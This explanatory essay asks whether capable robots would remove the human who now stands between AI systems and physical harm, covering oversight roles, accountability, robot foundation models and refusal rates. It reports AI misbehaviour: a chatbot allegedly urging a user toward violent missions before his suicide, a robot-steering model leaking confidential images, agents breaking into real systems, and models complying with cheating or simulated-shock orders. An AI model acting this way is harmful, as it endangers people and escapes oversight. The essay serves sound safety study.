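# Embodied AI and the loss of the human between an AI system and its physical effects

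## How AI systems reach the physical world, and where people stand in between

Embodied AI, or physical AI, is AI that senses the physical world and acts on it directly through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. Most AI systems have no such machine. A chatbot produces text and a scheduling program produces a list, and neither changes much outside the computer until a person reads the output and acts on it. This arrangement, called human mediation, interests people who work on AI safety because the person can refuse, stall, tell somebody else, or answer for the result afterwards. Some of them argue that capable robots would remove that person. Others reply that the person never provided much of a check, or that in practice people are still involved in operating the machines.

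Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a robot-safety lab called Convergent Robotics, define physical AI to exclude any system that acts through human intermediaries. Their definition requires at least one actuator (a motor, valve or other part that moves something) and some degree of autonomy, so it covers autonomous production lines as well as robots, drones and vehicles. Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI in Action*, a white paper from an automotive engineering congress, distinguish embodied AI from traditional automation. Traditional automation follows a preset sequence in an orderly setting, while embodied AI increasingly has to make choices that depend on its surroundings. A conveyor belt therefore falls outside the term, even though it moves heavy things all day without a person. The term is still imprecise, and Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied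 AI*, place it where classical robots and AI agents overlap and concede that it is partly a marketing label.

### One drum, four arrangements

In a hypothetical warehouse for industrial chemicals, the stock software works out that a misplaced drum of bleach should go to bay 14. The stock record doesn't show that somebody put hydrochloric acid there that morning. Bleach and acid give off chlorine gas when they mix, so a leak there could kill someone. The software makes the same mistake in each of the following cases, which differ in who stands between the software and the drum.

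Suppose the software only advises, showing a worker three suitable bays with bay 14 at the top. The worker picks one and moves the drum there with a hand truck. This worker is an *executor*, a person who carries out a physical action that an AI system has asked for or advised. The executor can choose among the bays and, on arrival, can see the labels on whatever is already there.

Now suppose the software instructs the worker. A voice in a headset says to take the drum to bay 14 and confirm, then reads out the next job. The worker is still an executor, because the drum doesn't move unless the worker moves it. But the worker no longer decides where the drum should go, only whether to do as the voice says.

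If the warehouse uses a robot that needs approval, there is no longer a human executor. The software plans the move, and a supervisor's screen shows the drum, the destination and two buttons. When the supervisor taps "approve", the robot lifts the drum. The supervisor is an *overseer*, a person who does not carry out the action but can approve, correct or stop it. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) calls the power to modify, reject or replace an action "intervention authority". An overseer holds this power, but software can hold it too. An overseer also depends on what the screen shows, and a screen that uses the same stock record as the planning software will not show the acid.

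In the final case, the robot receives the order from the stock software and carries it out alone. Someone may be watching a camera feed with a stop button within reach, or no one may be watching.

Engineers, soldiers and lawyers describe these positions in terms of a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* when nothing happens without that person's decision, as with the worker who takes advice, the worker who takes instructions and the supervisor who taps "approve". A person is *on the loop* when the action goes ahead by default while the person watches and can intervene. People are *out of the loop* when no one can intervene in time. Whether a robot that acts alone leaves people on the loop or out of it may therefore depend on a few seconds. A watcher with a stop button is on the loop if the robot needs forty seconds to cross the aisle, but out of it if the gripper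 crushes the drum in half a second.

### How a robot turns a sentence into movement

Robots have long moved goods in warehouses, but for decades each one needed software written for its particular job. A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on varied data, that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements across many tasks. The best-known kind is the vision-language-action model. To build one, developers start with a model that has already learned from the internet how pictures and words go together. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, so that it learns to reproduce the person's movements from the camera images and the task description. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (Häon and Stocking, 2026) describes one popular way of doing this. A language model builds its output from a fixed vocabulary of text fragments,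 and developers reassign the least-used fragments to stand for movements, so the model can produce a motion the same way it produces a sentence.

Once trained, the model runs in a cycle. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes the standard form. The model takes in the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints, and outputs a "chunk", a short run of future movements. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras supply new images, and the model computes the next chunk. Some systems compute the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the last one. GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, takes about 64 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 16 movements and issues commands 120 times a second. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small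 changes to the scene.

No person could approve 120 commands a second, so approval has to happen at a higher level. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes such levels in a model of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. An order such as "clean the kitchen" becomes a smaller step, such as "open the fridge door", and an image generator draws what the scene should look like once the step is going well. The action expert, a part of the model with 860 million of its roughly 5 billion parameters, produces the joint or gripper commands. The smaller steps can come from another trained model or from a person who talks the robot through the job, so the same robot can work under close human direction or with none. In the warehouse, the supervisor who tapped "approve" approved only a destination, and nobody approved the grip, the speed or the path.

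### What the person is there to do

We can know where a person stands in an automated system without knowing what they are there to do. Lawmakers who require a person in automated decisions seldom say what they want that person to achieve, according to *Humans in the Loop*, a paper by three American law professors (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The paper cites a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government.

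They use "in the loop" more broadly than the definition above, to include anyone involved in a particular decision, even a watcher whom others would place on the loop or a clerk who rubber-stamps everything. They also note that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. Elevators no longer have operators, so no human is in the loop if it covers only moving the car up and down, but every passenger is if it includes choosing the floor. The drum example is similar, since a robot that acts alone still follows a storage plan that a manager adopted. For questions about physical harm, it helps to draw the loop narrowly, around the single action of putting this drum in that bay, while remembering that many people outside the loop shaped that action.

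Crootof and colleagues give an illustrative list of nine roles that a human in the loop might fill. One person can hold several at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit a general answer to a particular case, or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient refuses transfusions |
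| Resilience | Act as a backstop, or stop the system, when it fails | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the plane into a nosedive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Spare people a serious judgement by machine alone | A human judge keeps a central part in sentencing, even if software predicts reoffending better |
| Accountability | Carry the liability or the blame | A doctor has the final say over a program's recommendation, and the responsibility that goes with it |
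| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | A reviewer is present mainly so that an agency can tick a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A driver stays at the wheel of an automated truck |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | A customer-service agent types a caller's details into a program |

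The roles require different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who gives reasons needs insight into how the system reached its answer, but no power to alter it. Crootof and colleagues remark that a person who is there only to absorb liability may need no power. Correcting errors is the role most people have in mind, but even reviewers with that role can leave many errors in place. Michigan once used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the accusations were still wrong.

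Once machines can do physical harm, the two most important jobs are stopping the harm beforehand and answering for it afterwards. The *circuit breaker* is the function of stopping or delaying a harmful action before it takes effect. It combines the resilience and friction roles with any correction that arrives in time. Anyone or anything that performs this function counts as a circuit breaker, including an alert supervisor or a sensor that halts a robot arm when somebody steps too close. The *locus of accountability* is the person or organisation that must explain a harm, can be sanctioned for it and owes repair.

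*Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) distinguishes between detecting danger, having the means to intervene and having the authority to act. A person needs all three to stop an AI system from causing physical harm. A forklift driver may see an acid label on a robot's load but have no way to stop the robot. A supervisor with a stop button may be unable to see the label. A new trainee may see the label and have a stop button, but not dare to stop a shipment without permission.

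A person can do either job without the other. For example, a lorry driver waiting at the loading dock might see the robot carrying bleach towards acid and press the emergency button. The driver would have stopped the robot, but no inspector would ask them to explain why the drum was heading for bay 14.

The reverse happened on the American destroyer USS John McCain, in a case that Crootof and colleagues retell. In August 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed control of the steering to pass from one station to another without the helmsmen noticing. When the ship changed direction unexpectedly, it seemed impossible to steer. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated two years later,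 nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. The captain had chosen the mode, but he was held accountable for a chain of events that he was in no position to stop once it had begun. Crootof and colleagues accept that responsibility can fairly rest on the human in the loop when that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

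### Accountability and its parts

"Accountability" can mean almost any good quality in an institution, so it needs a narrower definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the usual starting point, defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A robot that records every movement of its joints gives an inspector excellent evidence, but this openness is not accountability until somebody has to explain the recording.

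Accountability for harm by machines can be separated into four parts. *Explanation* comes first in time. If the bleach leaks into the acid and a worker breathes in chlorine, somebody must tell the safety inspector why the stock record was wrong and why nothing caught the error. *Sanction* is what the forum, the body that receives the explanation, can do in response, from a reprimand or a fine to prosecution. Bovens considers the possibility of sanctions essential, even if none is imposed, because without it the actor is only volunteering information.

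*Repair* means making good the loss, for instance by paying the worker's medical bills and lost wages. It can happen without punishment. Bovens prefers the neutral word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, are often effective at securing redress. A company may also dismiss its supervisor as punishment and still pay the injured worker nothing. *Deterrence* works in advance. A warehouse operator that expects the inspector's questions, the fine and the compensation bill has a reason to keep its stock records accurate, and Bovens counts prevention and anticipation as part of accountability.

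The accountable party need not be an individual or morally at fault. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi apply Bovens's accountability relationship to AI and note that groups and legal persons such as companies can be parties to it. They add that a party can be accountable without being morally responsible, as under strict liability, the legal rule that makes a party pay for a harm without proof of carelessness. The warehouse company could therefore owe the injured worker compensation even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. Philosophers separately debate whether there are "responsibility gaps", cases in which a machine causes harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

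Novelli and colleagues divide the accountability relationship into questions, including who is accountable, to whom, about what and by which standard. In the drum example, the inspector, the court and the safety rules may be the same in all four arrangements, but the parties who could be held accountable differ. When software advises a worker, the inspector probably starts with the worker who chose the bay. When a robot acts alone, the inspector has to start with the company that runs it, the robot's manufacturer and the developers of the model and the stock software.

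## The argument that robots would remove a human check, premise by premise

Häon and Stocking, who are setting up an institute for physical AI safety, start from the premise that an AI system with a harmful goal in the physical world often has to convince a human to act for it, but that a robot with a capable foundation model would not. In their bluntest example, building a weapon, a hacked chatbot or one whose training has left it with harmful goals would need people to do key parts of the work, while a sufficiently dexterous robot could collect the components and assemble them itself.

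Alt and colleagues agree with Häon and Stocking, writing that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands". They also think this dependence limits prosperity, because the supply and cost of labour restrict how much people can build, make and repair. They therefore hope robots will remove the cost of relying on the person whom Häon and Stocking describe as a bottleneck for harmful AI, but they expect serious dangers along with the savings.

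Perlo and colleagues, who approach the subject from public policy, list a lack of accountability among the social risks of embodied AI. They ask whom to blame and how to collect damages if a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ by mistake. They argue that if robots reach full automation, there will by definition be no humans in the loop to hold liable.

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step, but their claims fit together as five premises:

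1. AI systems now affect the physical world mainly through people.
2. Some of those people stop harmful actions before they take effect.
3. Those people also give accountability somewhere to attach, because an inspector or a court can question them and hold them to their answers.
4. Capable robots make those people unnecessary, and cost and speed favour dropping them.
5. Nothing automatically replaces both functions, the stopping and the answering.

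### Two conclusions that can come apart

One conclusion, about prevention, is that if no person stands between an AI system and its physical effects, some harmful actions that a person would have stopped will go ahead. This depends on premises 1, 2 and 4, and on the part of premise 5 that nothing else automatically takes over the job of stopping such actions.

The other conclusion, about accountability, is that after some harms it will be unclear who has to explain what happened, face a sanction or pay for the damage. This conclusion depends on premises 1, 3 and 4, and on the other part of premise 5, that no other party automatically becomes accountable. It does not depend on premise 2, because a safety inspector can question a warehouse worker even if that worker would have obeyed every instruction from the headset.

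The word "both" in premise 5 can obscure this difference. Suppose the warehouse fits its robot with a camera check that reads the labels in a bay before putting anything down. If the check works as well as an attentive worker, the prevention conclusion fails for this kind of mistake. But if chlorine escapes for some other reason, the inspector still has to work out who must answer for it. If instead a new law makes the warehouse company pay for any harm its robots do, that deals with much of the accountability problem, but the robot will still put the bleach next to the acid unless the company fits the camera to avoid paying.

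The argument doesn't depend on an AI system wanting anything, although Häon and Stocking put it that way. A worker who reads labels could catch a gap in the stock record as easily as a malicious instruction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. Their paper is a failure-mode analysis, which traces how a harm could come about and which safeguards would have to fail. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, since support for one step doesn't automatically support the whole path. The same applies to the five premises. Good evidence that robots are becoming more capable, for example, doesn't show whether the people they replace were stopping any harm.

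The prevention conclusion is only that one kind of check would disappear, not that robots would do more harm overall. People also misplace drums when they are tired or in a hurry, and a robot might do so less often. To find out whether total harm rises or falls, one would have to compare the harms that people used to stop with those they used to cause.

### Why the person would go, and what might take over

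Premise 4 combines a claim about what robots can do with a claim about what their owners will choose. Häon and Stocking concede that the first is not yet true in general. They write that handling objects has proved so difficult that today's leading AI systems would certainly find it easier to get a person to do something physical than to control a robot. Published success rates for current robot foundation models are typically around 80–90% in controlled benchmarks. Häon and Stocking expect robots to improve within years, and cite investment in the field. By mid-2026, start-ups developing robot foundation models had raised at least $7.9 billion, and those focused on general-purpose humanoid robots at least another $10.8 billion. This investment reflects what investors expect, which is weaker evidence than a robot that can do the work. Perlo and colleagues add that batteries, on-board computing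 power and range of motion still limit what robots can do, which gives designers some time.

The claim about incentives is better supported. Wages, danger and boredom are reasons to replace a worker, and the change can be hard to reverse. Alt and colleagues argue that once machines do most of the physical work in a sector, people redesign its spaces around what the machines do well, as has already happened in warehouses and ports. People also lose the practical understanding they would need to take the work back.

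Cost and speed, however, affect executors and overseers differently. A firm saves most of its wage bill by replacing the people who carry the drums. One supervisor for twenty robots costs comparatively little, so cost alone is a weak reason to dismiss the supervisor. Speed is a stronger reason, because a supervisor who must approve each movement slows all twenty robots. A firm could respond by letting the supervisor watch instead of approve, which would move the supervisor from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Governments can also prevent firms from removing the supervisor. Perlo and colleagues report that the European Union requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every drone flight, even when the drone navigates without the pilot's help.

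For the prevention part of premise 5, the obvious candidate to replace a person who refuses is a model trained to turn down harmful requests, as chatbots already are. Häon and Stocking doubt that this training will carry over to robots, and cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude steered a robot. When a user asked, the model photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and passed it on, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. One experiment about privacy can't establish how robots will respond to requests for physical harm, but it is a reason not to assume that refusals transfer.

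Another possible human check is a stop button. Alt and colleagues think that robots will make it harder to use, because shutting down a fleet may require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would let the operator stop the robots remotely, but it would also give hackers a way in and raise privacy concerns. Sienicki and Sienicki are more hopeful about arrangements that people set up beforehand. They argue that people can control a system without manually approving every action, because limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can also constrain it, provided they still work when conditions change.

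Commercial pressure will partly replace the human check. Häon and Stocking expect robot makers to fix frequent failures, because nobody will buy a home robot that fails one task in five. They worry more about robots that do very well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use. Customers can't easily see such defects before buying, so makers have less commercial reason to fix them.

On accountability, Perlo and colleagues claim that full automation leaves no human in the loop to hold liable. That is true by definition, but people outside the loop may still be liable. As with the drum, there are several candidates, and Perlo and colleagues add the person who gave the robot its latest instruction. They also ask whether the hardware's maker stops being liable when a new model runs on old hardware. The difficulty in these examples is that there are too many candidates and no settled way to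 choose between them.

Lawmakers can make the choice in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created the "authorised self-driving entity", typically a manufacturer or fleet operator. According to Perlo and colleagues, this entity takes on legal liability while the car drives itself and so stands in for the driver. The Act shows that a replacement is possible, but it doesn't refute premise 5, that no replacement comes automatically, because Parliament had to legislate for this one. Perlo and colleagues suspect that this was easier for cars because lawmakers could build on existing motoring rules. Care robots and teaching robots have no comparable body of law.

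### The lawsuit that illustrates the argument

These authors give the least support to premise 2, that people stop some harms. Their main example is a lawsuit, which fits the argument less well than they suggest.

On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company Alphabet in federal court in San Jose, California, over the death of his son Jonathan. Jonathan, who was 36 and lived in Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after about two months of conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. His father claims that Google was negligent and that Gemini is a defective product. The account of the conversations below comes from journalists' reports of the father's allegations.

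According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the family alleges that Gavalas began to carry out missions to "liberate" the chatbot, which he regarded as his wife. On 29 September he allegedly went armed with knives to a storage area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports that the robot was supposed to become the chatbot's body, and that Gemini's messages allegedly encouraged him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the evidence. No truck came. According to the Herald, he allegedly returned two days later, tried to get into a room at the same storage centre and again left with nothing.

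Häon and Stocking write that Gavalas gave up waiting and went home, and that with a robot in his place, the human bottleneck would not have stopped the AI from doing harm. But on the family's account, no human bottleneck stopped it. Gavalas went where the chatbot's messages sent him, and 9to5Google, a technology news site, quotes the complaint as stating that he was following the directives "to the letter". The family's lawyers attribute the outcome to luck. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, also mentions only a truck that never appeared, although the headline describes Gavalas as having "resisted". If a robot had been waiting at the storage site instead, it would not have found a truck either.

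The allegations do support premise 1. The chatbot could reach the storage site only through somebody willing to drive there, and finding such a person took time. Gavalas started using Gemini's voice feature on 12 August, about seven weeks before the first trip, and the conversations left a record throughout. According to the Miami Herald, the family alleges that the account was flagged 38 times for sensitive content in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told O'Brien that it was unclear whether anyone at Google had reviewed the most alarming exchanges. If these allegations are right, the need for a person to act gave an overseer time to step in, but nobody did. A system with its own robot might not have needed those seven weeks.

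The case also complicates premise 3, because a human carried out the actions and it still wasn't obvious who was responsible. The lawsuit treats him as the injured party and seeks to hold the company that made the chatbot accountable. If he had hurt someone at the storage site, prosecutors would probably have started with him, and his family might still have blamed Google. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Herald that no common-law rulings yet set expectations for how chatbot developers should design their products, warn customers or respond to troubling exchanges.

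Google described the conversation as fantasy role-play, and said that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The family alleges that Gemini answered no when he asked whether this was role-play. The complaint does not include full transcripts, according to the Herald, so outsiders can't judge the exchanges in context. Häon and Stocking note that the behaviour arose in a long conversation with one person, and say they know of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals on their own. They add that home robots will also have long conversations with their owners.

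No court had ruled on any of this by April 2026. That month, AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* reported that Google had filed neither an answer nor a motion in the case, and that the first case management conference was due on 2 June.

### "AI has no body"

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe sometimes point out that it has no body. Sienicki and Sienicki reply that "consequential influence is possible without one". They argue that a robotic body is one channel among several, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. Premise 1, that AI systems mostly have to rely on people for physical action, is a milder version of the doubters' point.

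Sienicki and Sienicki cite two research systems from 2023 as evidence. In ReAct, a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions in a test environment. In Toolformer, a model learns when to call another program and how to use the result. They caution that such results show particular kinds of tool use under test conditions, not that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure.

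During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents from several companies went further and broke into real computer systems outside the tests. People had designed the tests and started the agents, but no one had to carry out the break-ins for them. AI systems can therefore already take purely digital actions without human executors. The lack of a human executor has not prevented California from suing OpenAI over one of the incidents.

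Whether a break-in to a computer system has a physical effect depends on what the computer controls, and computers control many pumps, valves, locks and production lines. An AI system that could open a valve at a chemical plant would need neither a robot nor a persuaded human to have a physical effect. It would already count as physical AI under Alt and colleagues' definition. The important distinction is therefore between systems that can operate machinery and systems that can't, and a system without a robot can be either kind.

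The boundary can also move without any new hardware. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recommending an action and executing it are different responsibilities, and that permission to act directly can remove a chance to review the action beforehand. In the warehouse, the stock software might advise a manager to turn off the ventilation in an empty hall at night. If the manager later changes a setting to let the software control the fans itself, nobody checks any more whether the hall is really empty.

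These examples narrow premise 1 without overturning it. A networked machine can do only what it was built to do. Software can open or close a valve, but it can't make the valve carry a drum down an aisle. AI systems still mostly need people for physical work that involves moving around and handling varied objects, and this is the work that general-purpose robots would take over. A more accurate premise would be that AI systems depend on people for most physical tasks, except those that existing automated machines can do. The prevention conclusion then applies only to the remaining tasks, because a robot would not remove a human check where software already runs the machinery unsupervised.

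Even for those remaining tasks, an AI system can depend on a person without having to convince one. An agent that can send messages and spend money could order a second drum of acid, and a courier would deliver it. Premise 1 holds in this case, since a person carries the drum, but premise 2 is doubtful, because the courier sees a routine order and has no reason to refuse it.

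## Whether people refuse to carry out harmful instructions

People can only refuse to do harm that they recognise. Suppose scheduling software at a chemical company arranges for forty drums of waste to be dumped in a river because that is the cheapest option. The job takes ten people, including loaders, two lorry drivers and a guard at the gate. A driver who works out what the drums contain and where they are going can refuse to set off. The driver can also tell someone else, such as the police, or delay the trip, for instance by reporting faulty brakes so that the lorry is still in the yard when an inspector visits the next morning. A shortage of workers can also limit the harm. If only one driver is free that night, half the drums stay in the yard even though nobody has objected.

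Some of these checks are easier to get around than others. Replacing a driver who refuses may take one phone call, while a report to the police could end the whole plan.

### How small chances of refusal add up

A simple model shows why the number of people matters. Let n be the number of people a plan needs, and p the probability that any one of them stops it. If they decide independently, the plan goes ahead only when all n of them let it through, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that somebody stops it is therefore:

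1 − (1 − p)^n

Even if each of the ten people has only a 10% chance of stopping the dumping, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. But each person might see only a fragment of the plan. For example, a loader hears that a lorry needs filling, and the guard hears that the gate should stay open until midnight. If that cuts each person's chance of stopping the plan to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 10%. Someone who approves everything without looking adds nothing to the combined chance.

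If ten robots running the same model replaced the ten people, and all decided alike, either all would refuse or none would. If each robot had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of stopping the plan would stay near 10% however many robots it needed. Real copies would sometimes decide differently, because each robot has its own camera view and part of the job, and many models choose their outputs partly at random. Still, ten copies provide far fewer than ten independent chances of a refusal.

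People don't decide independently whether to refuse. They may share a boss, hear the same cover story, or watch what their colleagues do. Suppose a plan involves ten people, and a cover story fools all of them half the time. Otherwise, each person has a 20% chance of stopping the plan. Each person's overall chance of stopping it is 10%, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 45%, compared with 65% if they decided independently.

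The formula also assumes that one refusal is enough to stop the plan, which isn't true if the organiser can ask someone else. If 90% of drivers would refuse to dump the waste and the organiser asks thirty of them, the chance that all thirty refuse is only about 4%. It is harder for the organiser to get round drivers who tell others about the plan. If each driver who refuses has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who can intervene, the chance of at least one alert after twenty refusals is 64%.

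Identical robots could be a better check than people in only one respect, which is that a robot that refuses is harder to replace with one that complies. If one copy refuses, the next probably will too, so an organiser would have to reword the request or find a different model. Whether robots or people stop more harm therefore depends heavily on how often each refuses, which researchers can measure.

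### How often people and AI models agreed to cheat

The most direct comparison is in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the central experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for somebody else to report ten die rolls on their behalf. For each roll, the writer would earn the reported number in cents. An honest agent would report the actual rolls, and a fully dishonest one would report ten sixes.

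The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to OpenAI's model GPT-4. They did not tell the people or the model whether the writer had meant an instruction for a human or a machine. The people could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. People complied with instructions to cheat fully 42% of the time and GPT-4 did so 93% of the time, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study.

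A second experiment replaced the dice with a tax return. The instruction writers had earned money by sorting numbers, and 35% of the income they declared went to the Red Cross. The 869 people who acted as agents obeyed 26% of the instructions to declare no income, while the machine agents obeyed 61%.

In the tax experiment, people and machines were equally likely to refuse the dishonest instruction outright and declare the full income, at 35% each. The gap arose because another 39% of the people complied only partly, declaring some of the income, which the machines did only 4% of the time. Partial compliance helps when harm comes in degrees, as when a driver dumps half the drums and brings the rest back, but it helps less when the harmful act is a single step, such as opening a valve.

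Köbis and colleagues also gave the die-roll instructions to newer models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. For these models, general reminders about honesty usually failed to make refusal the most common response. The most effective safeguard was a line at the end of the user's instructions that flatly forbade misreporting the dice, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. The difference between Llama and the others suggests that a fleet of robots running several different models might offer more chances of refusal than the same number of robots running one model.

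The person who gives an instruction can also be a check, but this check weakened in experiments where people delegated to machines. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and only about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A dial lets people benefit from cheating without asking for it. But in the die-roll task, participants who gave instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans to. In a tax task, they asked machines slightly more often. If these results carry over to robots, a manager who has to tell a robot to dump waste in a river may hesitate more than one who tells it to minimise disposal costs.

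It is uncertain whether these findings carry over to instructions that cause physical harm. The die-roll task tests whether people will do something plainly dishonest for someone else when they have a small financial incentive. Earlier research found that behaviour in this task predicts petty dishonesty elsewhere, such as fare-dodging on public transport. But nobody in either task could get hurt, and the stakes were a few cents or dollars. The agents had no supervisor watching them, no job to lose and nobody to warn. They also saw the whole task, unlike a loader who is told only that a lorry needs filling.

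Some of these differences probably make real refusals more common, and others make them rarer. People who would file a false tax return may still refuse to injure someone, but they may also obey a manager who can sack them. Developers train models specifically to refuse requests for violence, and the models tested here came out in 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how a robot would behave in late 2026. The experiments support a more modest version of premise 2, that many people who understand a wrongful instruction will decline to carry it out fully, even when they would earn more by obeying. The 42% and 26% are not estimates of how many people would do physical harm.

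### Obedience to people, robots and chatbots

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s are the usual evidence that people can't be relied on to refuse harmful instructions. An experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a stranger who made mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the participants were not told so. In the basic version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

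Researchers who reanalysed Milgram's data write in Scientific American that the evidence is strongly against critics' long-standing suspicion that the participants saw through the set-up. They also count 20 replications around the world, some more faithful to the original than others, in which many people followed instructions to the point of causing others extreme distress. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more recent replication, which found that people were as likely to follow harmful orders from a woman in charge as from a man.

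When a participant in Milgram's experiments hesitated, the experimenter worked through four scripted prompts, from "please continue" to "you have no other choice, you must go on". Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, repeats a point by the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam that only the last prompt was a direct order, and that no participant continued after hearing it. This suggests that people continued more because the scientific project seemed worthwhile than because they were told to. If so, an AI system might be more likely to get people to carry out a harmful task by explaining why it was useful than by simply giving orders.

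Milgram's figure is also less bleak for a plan that needs several people. If 35% of people refuse before the end, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of ten refuses is about 99%. A refusal ended Milgram's session, but it might not end a plan whose organiser can find replacements. Participants who stopped late had already given what they believed were painful shocks, so their refusal limited the harm without preventing it. They also knew what they were supposedly doing to the other person, which somebody with a fragment of a plan does not. Soldiers differ from Milgram's participants because they can face punishment for disobeying.

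*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with robots as authorities, which gave mixed results. In one experiment, people doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more to a robot experimenter than to a human one. In another, people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot handed out. But when participants worked in a team with a human and a robot, they were more influenced by whichever of the two had authority. A robot's body doesn't seem to give it much authority by itself, but people may still obey a robot that an organisation has put in charge.

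Chatbots can be as effective as people at getting others to follow a pointless rule. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans twenty coins that vanished from a screen at one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep ten cents for each coin left. The rule, which nobody enforced, was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus. This took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Of those who learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of those who learned that another participant had chosen it.

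Only the participant lost anything by following the rule, and breaking it harmed nobody. The experiment therefore shows that people will defer to an AI system even when they lose by it, but not whether they would hurt someone else on its instructions. A headset in the warehouse that reads out one job after another relies on the same habit of compliance, and most of its instructions will be harmless.

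When people obey an AI system less than they would a human, they may not be doing so for moral reasons. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people were also less inclined to follow ethical recommendations from an AI supervisor. In two of their experiments, this was because people worried less about how an AI supervisor would judge them. A worker who ignores the headset for this reason might ignore its warning about acid as readily as its instruction to put bleach in bay 14.

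Researchers have also given AI models the participant's role, which gives some idea of how a system that replaced the human might behave. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 openly available models, with 240 runs each. A scripted experimenter told the model to press twelve buttons in order of increasing shock and had up to five replies ready for refusals. Most models reached or came close to the last button, often while producing text that expressed distress. CTech reports a similar result from Israeli researchers, who found that nearly 80% of the AI models they tested, including ChatGPT and Gemini, gave a simulated fatal shock and afterwards judged it immoral.

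In the experiment by Pihlakas and Dagohoy, the model had to begin each reply with a fixed word that showed whether it had pressed the button or refused. Refusals often broke this format. The surrounding software then discarded the reply and asked again, which could end with the model pressing the button. Unlike a lorry driver, who can refuse in any words as long as he doesn't drive, a robot can refuse effectively only if its control software recognises the refusal.

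Nobody received a shock in any of these runs, and the models handled only text. Pihlakas and Dagohoy also switched off content filtering. A warehouse robot may well take its orders from another model that plans the work, and Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which AI agents cast as subordinates were more likely to follow unsafe requests from agents cast as their superiors.

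### People hired by AI agents

The hardest case for premise 2 is a stranger whom an AI agent hires for a single errand. Such a person knows little about the employer or the purpose, and is easy to replace. AI agents can hire people this way on RentAHuman, a website that two software developers launched in February 2026. An agent searches profiles by location, skill and hourly rate, then either contacts someone or posts a task, which the site calls a bounty. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, typically a photograph. People can post tasks too.

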